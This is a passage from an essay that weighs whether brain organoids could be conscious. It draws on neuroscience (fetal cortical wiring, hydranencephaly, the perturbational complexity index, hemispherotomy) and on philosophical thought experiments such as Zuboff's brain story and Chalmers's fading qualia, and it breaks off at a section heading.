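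Researchers usually conclude that large numbers of synapses aren't enough for consciousness. The cases show only that a person can be conscious without a cerebellum. A cerebellum could in principle have experiences of its own that the person never reports, though hardly anyone believes this. If it has none, then 69 billion neurons in layered local circuits aren't enough for consciousness, and the two million or so in an organoid can't be enough by number alone.

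Not everyone agrees that the cerebellum is irrelevant to consciousness. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness*, a 2022 brain-imaging study, found that patterns of activity in the cerebellum vary somewhat with a person's level of consciousness. But the cerebellum receives much of its input from the cortex, so its activity would probably change whenever the cortex's did.

### How a fetus wires its cortex

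A fetus acquires its circuits over several months, so one can ask which of them are in place when consciousness might begin. Doctors usually count weeks of gestation from the mother's last period, but many anatomists count from conception, about two weeks later. The "24 weeks" often cited in this debate can therefore mean two different stages of development.

The first synapses of the future cortex form mostly outside the cortical plate, the sheet that becomes the mature cortex. Many lie in the subplate, a temporary layer beneath it. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes how fibres from elsewhere in the brain grow into the subplate, form temporary circuits there and wait for months before they move up into the cortical plate. Counted from conception, the main steps are:

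- **12 to 14 weeks.** Synapses are present in the forming subplate, according to *Development of the basic architecture of neocortical circuitry in the human fetus*.
- **15 to 25 weeks.** Synapses in the subplate become more numerous. *New insights into the development of the human cerebral cortex* cautions that recordings from tissue at 19 to 21 weeks found few that worked.
- **From about 24 weeks.** The first synapses appear in the cortical plate, and activity gradually shifts there from the subplate. Around this time fibres from the thalamus begin to connect with the cortex itself.
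- **27 to 29 weeks.** Activity in the thalamus and the visual part of the cortex becomes coordinated most rapidly. *Fetal development of functional thalamocortical and cortico–cortical connectivity* found this by scanning fetuses in the womb, and gives the dates as 29 to 31 weeks of gestation.

Some of the subplate's earliest spontaneous activity seems to pass through direct junctions between cells rather than chemical synapses. A fetal brain can therefore have coordinated activity before it has much of a synaptic circuit. Synapses also form about ten weeks before the thalamus connects to the cortex, so a theory that requires only synapses gives a much earlier date for consciousness than one that requires loops between regions.

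### Before or after birth?

The most common anatomical argument is that experience needs connections between thalamus and cortex. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development*, a review that found only eight relevant papers, concludes on these grounds that consciousness before 24 weeks of gestation is rather unlikely. The argument gives an earliest date for consciousness but doesn't show that consciousness begins as soon as the fibres arrive.

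Behaviour gives some support to the view that consciousness starts in the last third of pregnancy. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* notes that fetuses respond to touch, sound and pain, and that newborns show signs of memory. But reflexes can produce responses without any experience, and fetuses show too few behaviours to make it easy to tell the two apart. *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether consciousness requires emotion, memory or volition. If consciousness means experience of any kind, then by definition it requires none of these, so a fetus's lack of memory or volition would be only weak evidence that it isn't conscious.

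On one late-onset view, the fetus has much of the necessary wiring but sleeps until birth. Animal research by David Mellor and colleagues in the 2000s suggested that chemicals in the womb keep it sedated. *The fetal pain paradox* argues that these chemicals have an anaesthetic effect only when researchers inject them at high doses, and that a fetus can be roused. The first point is a serious problem for the view. The second is weaker, because a fetus could be asleep until it is roused, just as an adult can.

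Other arguments for a late start come from theories that require more than sensory processing. Tononi and Koch mention that infants between 6 and 16 months have a weaker and later version of the P300, a brain wave that is a sign of global broadcast in adults. If consciousness required the P300, even newborns might not be conscious. But the P300 is also absent in many minimally conscious patients and in some brain-damaged people who can communicate, so its absence in a newborn is poor evidence that the newborn is unconscious.

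Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, polled people at two leading consciousness conferences. Most thought that newborns are conscious. The most popular view of when consciousness begins was after 24 weeks of gestation but before birth, and the most popular location for its neural basis in infants was the sensory cortex. These are opinions, and many probably rest on the same anatomical facts, but they suggest that few specialists think consciousness requires a mature prefrontal cortex.

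None of these dates applies to an organoid of the same age. By 30 weeks, a fetus's thalamus has connected to its cortex, while a cortical organoid of that age has no thalamus.

### Children born with almost no cortex

The anatomical argument assumes that consciousness depends on the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker challenged this in 2007 by pointing to children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which a stroke or other injury in the womb destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres. Fluid fills the space, but the brainstem usually survives.

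Doctors have often described such children as vegetative, but Merker spent time with several of them and their families and found the children awake and alert for much of the day. They smiled, laughed and cried at what seemed the right times, treated familiar people differently from strangers, and had favourite toys or tunes. Merker thought it implausible that they had no conscious experience. He also noted that rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth still play, mate and care for their young.

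Merker's explanation was that basic consciousness arises in the upper brainstem, which includes the midbrain. To decide what to do next, an animal must combine information about where things are, what its body needs and which movements it can make. Merker argued that the upper brainstem combines this information, and that the cortex adds detail to an experience the brainstem makes possible.

*When does consciousness arise?* (2026) develops a similar theory around two brainstem systems. The ascending reticular activating system keeps the whole brain alert by releasing chemical signals throughout it. The periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, combines signals from the body and makes states feel good or bad. Both mature much earlier than the cortex and seem to begin working well before birth, so the paper dates the start of consciousness by their development rather than by the arrival of thalamic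 fibres.

Critics can argue that the children only look conscious, because brainstem circuits may produce smiles and cries without any feeling. Most of the children also have some cortex left, which might explain their behavior. Merker answered that the remnants usually belong to the visual cortex, yet the children tend to respond better to sounds than to sights, the opposite of what one would expect if the remnants produced these responses. This is a good reply about hearing, but the remnants could still contribute to something else.

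Adults with widespread damage to the cortex or thalamus are harder for the theory to explain. They can have a working brainstem, open their eyes, and sleep and wake in cycles, yet show no sign of awareness for years. They may have simple feelings that they can't express, or a brainstem may be able to support consciousness only if it developed without a cortex and reorganised as a result.

Damage to the upper brainstem can also put a person in a coma. But Tononi and Koch treat activity there as a background condition for consciousness, like a heartbeat. On this view, consciousness depends on the brainstem but isn't produced there. The 2022 imaging study found that activity beneath the cortex predicted people's level of consciousness even on its own, which both sides would expect.

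If Merker is right, the first premise of the argument about organoids still holds in a weaker form, because the midbrain is also full of synaptic circuits. But loops between thalamus and cortex would not be necessary for consciousness, and the lack of a proper cortex would not be enough to rule out that an organoid is conscious.

### Should anyone worry about midbrain organoids?

In 2021, the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning used the midbrain theory to argue for caution. Researchers already grow organoids that model the midbrain. Birch and Browning reasoned that if serious scientists think a midbrain can be enough for experience, the missing cortex shouldn't reassure us about such organoids.

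Croxford and Bayne reply that the theory doesn't imply this. Merker's claim concerns a midbrain working in an animal, where it combines signals from the senses and the body and selects between movements. A midbrain organoid in a dish contains some of the right types of cell, but it has no such signals to combine or movements to select between.

This seems right about present organoids. Another reason for doubt is that most midbrain organoids are models of Parkinson's disease, so researchers steer them towards the dopamine-producing neurons near the midbrain's floor. Merker's theory gives a central role to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain's roof, which combines maps of sights, sounds and touches. A midbrain organoid can therefore lack most of what the theory is about.

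However, Birch and Browning's precautionary argument requires only a realistic possibility that a midbrain organoid is conscious. Researchers could make that possibility more realistic by growing the missing parts and connecting them to sensors, much as they have already fused thalamus with cortex.

### What can a bee's brain add?

A honeybee has about 800,000 neurons, according to Tononi and Koch. An organoid 4 millimetres across might have over twice as many, so anyone who thinks bees are conscious can't say that organoids have too few neurons to be conscious.

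Bees learn flexibly and find their way through mazes, and their neurons form feedback circuits up to ten times as dense as those in the mammalian cortex. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that the insect brain does much the same job as the vertebrate midbrain, and that on Merker's theory insects should therefore have experiences too. Tononi and Koch are more cautious, because people type or adjust their grip on an object without conscious thought, so skilled behaviour may not need experience. It is also unclear whether the bee's central complex, a hub that helps it navigate, is more like our cortex or our cerebellum when it comes to experience.

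If bees are conscious, then consciousness requires neither a cortex nor a thalamus, and a very small but well-organised circuit can be enough. But whether bees are conscious is itself disputed, so their example does little to settle other disputed cases.

### Testing a brain with a magnetic pulse

Behaviour is a poor guide in all these cases because it can occur without experience, and experience can occur without it. Some unresponsive patients may be conscious but unable to show it. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is an attempt to find out without asking the patient to do anything. It owes much to Marcello Massimini, who wrote the 2018 article on organoids with Lavazza. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced it in 2013. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting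 the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, describe the procedure:

1. **Pulse.** A magnetic coil held against the head stimulates a patch of undamaged cortex about every two seconds. The patient hears a masking noise, so that the click of the coil doesn't cause a response of its own.
2. **Recording.** Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response. Software removes signals from the eyes and muscles and estimates where in the cortex the response occurred.
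3. **Thresholding.** A statistical test marks each location at each moment with a 1 if the pulse reliably changed the activity there, and with a 0 if it didn't. The result is a large grid of ones and zeros that covers the period from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse.
4. **Compression.** An algorithm of the kind that shrinks computer files counts how many new patterns it needs to reproduce the grid.

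Three short sequences show how the counting works. The algorithm reads each one from left to right and starts a new piece whenever it reaches something it couldn't have copied from earlier in the sequence.

| Sequence | Divided into pieces | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 |

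If the grid has $L$ entries and divides into $c$ pieces, then

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the grid, which depends only on the proportion of ones. Dividing by $H$ corrects for the fact that a grid with very few ones, or very few zeros, is easier to compress. A large random grid would score about 1. Random noise in the brain doesn't produce a high score, however, because the third step keeps only activity that reliably follows the pulse.

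The score is therefore high only if the pulse reaches many areas and affects them in different ways. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* explains that when a person is awake, activity spreads from the stimulated spot to distant regions and keeps changing for about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep the first response is larger, but it stays local and soon fades. In *Consciousness and complexity*, Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) predict something similar in the cerebellum, where a pulse to one patch should hardly affect the others, but they say that experiments have yet to confirm this.

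### How well does the test work?

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some had been awake, dreaming or under ketamine, and others reported no experience after deep sleep or anaesthesia with other drugs. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error.

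They then applied the same cut-off to patients who couldn't communicate. It classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious. These patients show small but definite signs of awareness, such as occasionally following an object with their eyes. Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no such signs, also scored above the cut-off.

Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test on 24 patients in Moscow, and the people who analysed the recordings didn't know the diagnoses. The index was high in 11 of the 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of the 11 vegetative ones. Three of those four had a follow-up after six months, and one had become minimally conscious. Three patients are too few to show whether a high index predicts recovery. In half of the patients, the researchers could stimulate only one site, so they may have missed complex responses elsewhere.

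*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 expert review, describes a later version of the test that is faster, needs fewer electrodes and detects 91.9% of minimally conscious patients. The pulse also gives better results than observing the brain's resting activity. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found high scores in all their minimally conscious patients, including some whose resting rhythms looked much less promising.

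The perfect result in the 150 volunteers depends on trusting their reports. A person who had an experience in deep sleep and forgot it would count as unconscious. No one can check whether the vegetative patients with high scores are conscious, although it seems sensible to treat them as if they might be. Bayne, Seth and colleagues warn in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) that a test with few false positives in one population may have many in another, so the 0.31 figure has no established meaning outside the human brain.

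The index is still informative about circuits, because deep sleep lowers it drastically without removing any connections. Sarasso and colleagues explain that cortical neurons in deep sleep tend to respond briefly to an input and then fall silent. The silence stops the input's effects from spreading. In some brain-injured patients, complexity and consciousness both returned when these silent periods disappeared. So neurons need both the right wiring and a state in which they can keep responding to one another.

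### Islands of awareness

All these patients' brains are still connected to a body. Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked in 2020 whether there could be an "island of awareness", a conscious system that receives no input from its body or the world and can produce no output. They considered brains kept alive outside the skull, organoids, and hemispheres that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain.

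Surgeons can treat severe epilepsy in children with a hemispherotomy, which cuts the connections from the diseased hemisphere to the thalamus, the brainstem and the other hemisphere. They leave the diseased hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The child goes on living with the other hemisphere, often quite well, but cannot report what happens in the disconnected one.

Two small imaging studies found that the isolated hemisphere keeps many of its normal networks, including the default mode network, which is linked to inward-focused thought. One research group suggested that the hemisphere might have dreamlike experiences. But these networks can also persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, so their presence isn't strong evidence of such experiences.

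Colombo, Favaro, Bayne, Seth, Massimini and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded the brain's electrical activity in ten such children while they were awake, once within a year before surgery and again between about 7 and 35 months after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers compared the recordings from before and after surgery, the two hemispheres, and both hemispheres with those of 44 healthy children awake and asleep.

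They measured very slow waves, below two cycles per second, and also how quickly the power of the signal falls as frequency rises. This fall roughly follows

$$P(f) \propto f^{\beta}$$

where $f$ is the frequency and $\beta$, the spectral exponent, is negative. If $\beta$ is −2, the power at 10 cycles per second is a hundredth of the power at 1. If it is −3, it is a thousandth. More negative values are typical of deep sleep, anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

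After surgery, slow waves became stronger and the exponent more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The exponent there lay between the typical values for the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep, while in the connected hemisphere it stayed in the waking range. Part of each child's brain was thus in a state resembling deep sleep while the child lay awake or watched cartoons, and in some cases it still was years later. Activity in the diseased cortex was already slightly slow before the operation, but it slowed much more afterwards.

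Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that consciousness in the isolated hemisphere is probably absent or reduced. Slow waves don't rule out consciousness. People woken from the deepest sleep report no experience only about 70% of the time, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite very strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also have missed a small area of the hemisphere that was more awake than the rest. However, the hemisphere's slow waves resembled a small, local type that in ordinary sleepers predicts a report of no experience. A magnetic pulse would be a better test, because the complexity of brain activity stays high in conscious people with Angelman syndrome, but the researchers didn't use one.

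The isolated hemisphere has billions of neurons, cortical layers, long connections between its areas, and plenty of local feedback, which is far more circuitry than any organoid has. If it is unconscious, then the claim that any feedback loop is enough for consciousness is false. That claim is the version of recurrent processing theory that single organoids probably satisfy.

It would also suggest that the disconnected hemisphere is probably missing input from below the cortex, since the connected hemisphere also lost its links to the other side but showed no significant slowing. A lack of sensory input doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because dreamers are conscious with very little of it. The brainstem and thalamus also supply chemical and electrical signals that keep cortical neurons responsive. Without these signals, an intact circuit may fall back into slow waves.

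Colombo and colleagues mention that tissue size also matters. In animals, large isolated slabs of cortex produce continuous slow waves, while small ones are silent for long periods between bursts. The young organoids of Trujillo and colleagues also had long silences between bursts, and behaved much more like a small slab than like an awake brain.

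## Do the connections matter, or only the activity and the function?

A hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected keeps much of its wiring but loses the activity of an awake brain. Philosophers have imagined the opposite case, in which every neuron fires just as it would in an awake brain but no neuron affects any other. If such a brain would be conscious, synapses matter only because they normally produce the right activity. Otherwise, consciousness also depends on the connections themselves.

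### A brain in billions of baths

Zuboff (1981), in *The Story of a Brain*, told this as a short story. A young man's body is rotting, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and make its neurons fire in the patterns that pleasant experiences would produce. They assume that an experience depends only on the pattern of firing. Then a drunken watchman splits the brain in two, and the story continues:

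1. The scientists think of joining the halves by wire or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late.
2. Instead, they fit each half with a device that plays the impulses it would have received from the other half. Both halves now fire as before, although neither affects the other.
3. Since the halves no longer interact, the scientists put them in different laboratories and see no reason to run them on the same day.
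4. Over ten centuries their successors divide the brain further, until each neuron has its own bath and its own attendant.
5. One attendant realises that neurons of every type are firing all the time in ordinary people's heads. If connections don't matter, those firings already add up to every possible experience, and the baths are unnecessary.

This result is absurd, and it also undermines the theory that led to it. The evidence that brains produce experience comes from observation. If scattered firings can produce any experience, they could have produced those observations too, and nobody would have reason to trust the observations.

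At each stage, the character Cassander objects that the scientists may be discarding something essential, such as the closeness of the halves, their causal connection or their timing. The others always reply that the change would make no difference to any neuron. Zuboff's ending suggests that at least one of these conditions matters, but doesn't show which. Requiring the right timing isn't enough to avoid that ending, because among enough heads there will always be a neuron of the right type firing at the right moment. Causal connection is a better candidate, since it distinguishes a brain from neurons that happen to fire in the same pattern.

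### Recording a brain and playing it back

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, turned the story into a thought experiment that extends real laboratory methods. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it while researchers record every spike in her brain. The researchers then make three changes, and after each one the reader has to decide whether she still sees green.

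| Step | What the researchers do | The difficulty with answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Force every neuron's voltage to follow the recording, which overrides all input from other neurons | The same firing came with an experience the first time |
| 2. Block | Continue the replay but use light to disable the receptors at every synapse in the brain | The synapses already had no influence on firing in step 1 |
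| 3. Cut | Remove the visual cortex and continue the replay in both pieces | Disconnecting the same neurons chemically made no difference |

Anyone who answers "yes" three times has no obvious reason to object to further cuts, and ends up with Zuboff's scattered neurons. Answering "no" at step 1 means giving up the idea that firing is enough for experience. Including other activity, such as calcium levels or transmitter release, leaves the same choice because, as Gidon and colleagues point out, one can imagine recording and replaying that too.

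Step 1 seems the best place to stop, because there the neurons cease to affect one another. Integrated information theory implies this answer. On electromagnetic field theories, one need not stop until step 3, when moving the tissue changes the shape of the field. Recurrent processing theory is less clear. If feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, the replay makes them fire too. Lamme could add that feedback matters in itself, but he would need to explain why. Gidon and colleagues admit that dendritic integration theory, which Aru and Larkum helped to develop, doesn't settle the matter either.

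They also compare the brain to a heart. If researchers replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, it would still pump blood, even though the cells no longer triggered one another. This suggests that replaying a brain's activity would likewise preserve experience. One reply is that some things consist of interaction. If two actors in separate rooms each read out one side of a recorded telephone call at the original times, they would speak the same words as the callers but wouldn't be having a conversation. The comparison with the heart assumes that experience is more like pumping than like conversation, which is the point in dispute.

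Gidon and colleagues seem too optimistic in calling the replay a decisive way to separate the two views. A human brain has over a million times as many neurons as the largest electrode array they mention has channels, but the test would have a problem even if every neuron could be replayed. The woman presses the button in every step because the replay also drives the neurons that move her finger. Replaying only her visual cortex wouldn't help, because the rest of her brain would receive the same signals as before and she would report green whether or not she saw it.

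### A device that does nothing

People who agree that causal connection matters can mean two different things by it. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, distinguishes the two meanings using a simulated network of five neurons. Green light makes all five fire, while red or blue light makes only one of them fire. The researchers recorded the response to green and then attached a simulated device to each neuron. The device compares the neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only if the two differ.

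When the network receives green light again, the device doesn't need to inject anything, and the neurons make one another fire just as they did before. But if the light had been red, the device would have forced the green response. The network can therefore no longer respond in any other way, although its present activity is unchanged.

The idle device makes no difference if experience depends on neurons actually making one another fire. But if experience depends on what the neurons would have done in other circumstances, switching on an idle device could change or end it. Theories that identify consciousness with computation seem to require the second view, because if we ignore what would have happened in other circumstances, almost any object that changes over time, even a rock, could count as running the program.

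Integrated information theory also accepts the second view. *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails* objects that if a person's colour-sensitive neurons are silent, the reason for their silence leaves no trace in the person, so it is hard to see how that reason could affect what the person experiences.

One reply is that the device only hides what the neurons can do, just as packing a wine glass in foam keeps it from breaking without making the glass itself less fragile. This reply depends on the device not being part of the system, but the 2025 paper argues that a functionalist has to count it as part.

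An organoid on its own passes both tests, because its neurons make one another fire and could have responded differently to different input.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The replay keeps the neurons and removes their influence on one another. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, did the reverse, in an argument that develops earlier versions by Zenon Pylyshyn and others. Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside input. The definition doesn't mention what the parts are made of. Chalmers claims that two systems with the same organisation, in enough detail, have the same experiences. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The first argument runs:

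1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same organisation, has no experience.
2. One could turn the brain into the copy by replacing its neurons one by one with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. Along the way, experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron would remove a whole field of rich experience, which is implausible.
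5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees pale pink but sincerely says he sees bright red. Joe is attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. This is also implausible.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

The second argument concerns copies whose experiences differ from the original's, such as a copy that sees blue where the original sees red. If we replace a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one of the ten replacements must change the colour by an amount that would ordinarily be noticeable. If we instead install the chips for that tenth as a backup with a switch, flipping the switch would make the person's experience "dance" between two colours. The person could never notice the change, because the organisation stays the same.

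If these arguments work, synapses are replaceable. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced by chips, an ordinary digital link can join them, and once every neuron has been replaced, no neurotransmitter is left. However, the arguments show only that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, not that consciousness requires it, since systems organised quite differently might be conscious too. Zuboff's story gives some support to the claim that organisation is required, because it suggests that firing without organisation isn't enough.

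The fifth step is the weakest. The philosopher John Searle described a patient who goes blind during the replacement and hears their own voice say, against their will, that they see red. Chalmers has a good reply to this version, which is that the patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the new panic. But Joe might fail to notice that anything is wrong. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it at all absurd that introspection could miss a real change in such a case. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question by calling Joe perfectly healthy, which assumes that only organisation matters. If experience depends on neurons, replacing them could damage Joe's access to his own experience without changing his behaviour.

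Some people with brain damage are blind and insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's isn't. That is a real difference, but these patients still show that people can be wrong about what they are experiencing.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, avoids having to say that Joe is wrong about his experience. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replaced the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, it would at some point become unclear whether the statue was still a bronze, but it would never become a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, it may become unclear whether Joe still has his original vivid experience without his ever having a duller one, in which case he has no faded experience to be mistaken about.

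This reply requires that consciousness has borderline cases and that the neurons for sight, hearing and so on produce experience only as parts of one overall pattern. If the second assumption were false, someone could replace all of Joe's visual neurons first and leave him definitely blind but unaware of it. Both assumptions are controversial, though neither is far-fetched, so Chalmers's argument gives a reason to think neurons are replaceable but falls well short of proving it.

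Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that exact replacement makes sense. A chip might respond a millisecond late or fail to change with use as a neuron does, and such differences would accumulate. Chalmers replied that neurons are noisy anyway, so a copy only has to stay within the range of what the brain might have done. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adds that nitric oxide, a signalling molecule, diffuses freely through cell membranes, so chips would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could build the silicon copy, but they don't refute Chalmers's claim that such a copy would be conscious if it had the same organisation.

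To test whether synapses in particular matter, one can imagine replacing only the synapses with tiny devices that have the same effects at the same times. All the living neurons would remain, with their membranes and metabolism, so many of the doubts about silicon neurons would not apply. Someone who thinks this replacement would end experience has to explain what a synapse contributes besides its effects on the cells it joins.

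### Does the tissue have to be alive?

Searle, who called his view biological naturalism, held that brains cause consciousness through their biological powers, much as stomachs digest food, and that simulating digestion on a computer doesn't digest a pizza. He didn't specify which powers matter. Gidon and colleagues therefore read his view as leaving open whether their participant loses consciousness, and if so, at which step.

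Block has suggested that consciousness might depend on the constant alternation in nervous systems between electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them. If so, chemical synapses would matter in themselves. Godfrey-Smith points out that there are ordinary engineering reasons for the alternation, since purely chemical signalling is slow and a purely electrical network would be hard to rewire through experience. We still lack a reason to think that the alternation has anything to do with feeling.

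Godfrey-Smith's own proposal combines the network of neurons that affect each other through synapses with the slower electrical rhythms that spread across much of the brain. These rhythms come partly from ion movements too weak to cause a spike. An ordinary experience includes what one sees, one's mood and how one's body feels, all at once. Godfrey-Smith thinks a large pattern of activity that many influences can alter at once has the right structure to explain this.

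Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies, which have about 200,000 neurons. In one experiment, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the flies' brains locked in time to the flicker of the object they were attending to, normally the larger one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the flies attended to it more, and the rhythms shifted toward its flicker.

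Godfrey-Smith (2026) concedes in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* that this is weaker evidence than changing the rhythms directly and observing an effect. Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Block has asked why flickering electric lights, which might disturb the rhythms, have no obvious effect on experience. Attention is also different from consciousness, since a fly could select an object without experiencing it. The proposal is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence from flies doesn't show that the rhythms contribute to experience.

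Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, so it differs from the view that every cell is sentient. His main argument is that what a brain does can't easily be separated from what it is. For instance, some spikes seem to protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so its signalling partly helps keep it alive. Living cells also continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries, which computers don't. Seth connects this with the role of prediction in perception and in regulating the body.

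In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that experience depends on them, since the brain's other abilities also depend on its staying alive.

Seth and Godfrey-Smith write mainly about whether computers could be conscious, and their doubts about silicon don't apply to organoids, which are living tissue and can produce their own rhythms. Godfrey-Smith says that organoids "are a different matter" from AI systems and may pose practical problems quite soon. He also thinks consciousness involves a point of view built from sensing and action, which an organoid in a dish lacks.

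### A threshold or a slope?

If there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious tissue, and a growing organoid can cross it, some tiny change must make the organoid conscious. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it intuitive that consciousness has no borderline cases. Mogensen argues that the absence of borderline cases is hard to reconcile with gradual evolution, unless one accepts an extreme view such as panpsychism or the denial that anything is conscious.

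However, gradual changes can have abrupt effects. Mogensen discusses a model in which the vividness of experience, $H$, changes over time according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

where $L$ stands for the number of active neurons on some suitable scale. At $L = 0$, vividness can settle at 1. As $L$ falls to −0.25, the stable level declines smoothly to about 0.71. Any further fall leaves zero as the only stable level, so experience dies away completely.

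Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that $H$ still passes through every value on its way to zero. The model does show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. A more realistic example is a network whose activity becomes self-sustaining once feedback is strong enough, though the jump in activity need not mark the start of experience.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of gradualism. On the weak kind, a sharp line separates systems that have experience from those that don't, and experience above the line can be more or less rich. Something that is "partly a subject" can then only be a definite subject with a very simple experience. On the strong kind, which he favours, there is no sharp line, so there may be no fact about whether an organoid that is "partly a subject" has any experience at all.

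If consciousness depends on something with vague limits, such as a broadcast reaching "enough" systems or a pattern counting as brain activity, we should expect borderline cases. There might then be no yes-or-no answer to whether an organoid is conscious, even if we knew its wiring completely. Borderline cases are hard to accept because even the faintest experience seems to be definitely an experience. But imagining one from the inside is a poor test, since whatever we imagine will be an experience.

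The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a third meaning, which Mogensen discusses. Joe's experience might have the same quality as the original but be smaller in *quantity*, in the way that one person in pain involves less pain than two. Half of one person's pain is hard to define on this view, and the view gives no reason to think that an organoid's experience would be partial in this way.

### What becomes of the first premise

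Whether consciousness requires synaptic circuits, as the first premise says, depends on what synapses are supposed to contribute:

| What matters for consciousness | The first premise |
|---|---|
| Only the pattern of firing | False, because disconnected neurons could fire in the right pattern |
| Neurons affecting one another | True of connections, but other links could replace synapses |
| Functional organisation, if it is necessary as well as sufficient | True only of organisation |
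| Alternation between electrical and chemical signals (Block) | Close to true as stated |
| A synaptic network together with large-scale rhythms (Godfrey-Smith) | True of nervous systems, but an artificial system could have physical equivalents |
| Being alive (Seth) | Not established, because cells can live without synapses |

The view that only firing matters leads to Zuboff's absurd conclusion, so some kind of causal connection is probably necessary. The case that the connections must be chemical synapses is much weaker, because nobody has explained why a substitute with the same effects on living neurons would prevent experience. The premise is therefore most defensible as a claim that consciousness requires the right organisation. Knowing that an organoid has synapses, or that its wiring is incomplete, isn't enough to tell whether it has that organisation.

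## Does a circuit need a body and a history?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists don't think an organoid alone in a dish would be conscious, even if it had the right organisation. They argue that it has never had a body, that nothing in it represents anything, that it has nothing to be aware of, or that it isn't the sort of thing that can have experiences.

Croxford and Bayne make the most detailed case, which covers only organoids that have no senses and no way to act. An earlier review had counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, which differ in what they imply about organoids. Croxford and Bayne therefore look for conditions that most theorists should accept whichever theory they favour, and they propose one about bodies and one about representations.

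### The embodiment constraint

According to the embodiment constraint, a brain has a real chance of being conscious only if it has had a body and has sensed and acted on the world.

Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli make a stronger claim about the body. They compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which could go through all its usual internal states without digesting anything. In their view, the brain likewise wouldn't experience anything, because perceptual experience is an interaction between an organism and its surroundings. Croxford and Bayne find this view too controversial to settle the matter. Someone who hallucinates a dog has an experience without interacting with a dog, and imagining and dreaming seem even less like interactions with one's surroundings.

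Croxford and Bayne's own argument starts from the view that conscious states are brain states. Having brain states would not be enough to make an organoid conscious, because a person in dreamless sleep or a seizure has them too. To find out which kinds of brain state are conscious, scientists have to start with brains they know to be conscious, and all of those belong to animals that have sensed and acted. Croxford and Bayne compare consciousness to reading. Someone who had never seen writing might be able to read, but as far as anyone knows, only people who have dealt with text can.

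This shows that we lack positive evidence of consciousness in a brain that never had a body. But all the brains we know to be conscious also grew from an egg cell, and few people think that consciousness requires one. A shared feature matters only if there is a reason to think the capacity in question depends on it. Reading depends on experience because writing systems are arbitrary and readers have to learn them. It is less obvious why feeling pain would require similar learning.

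### What cataracts reveal about wiring

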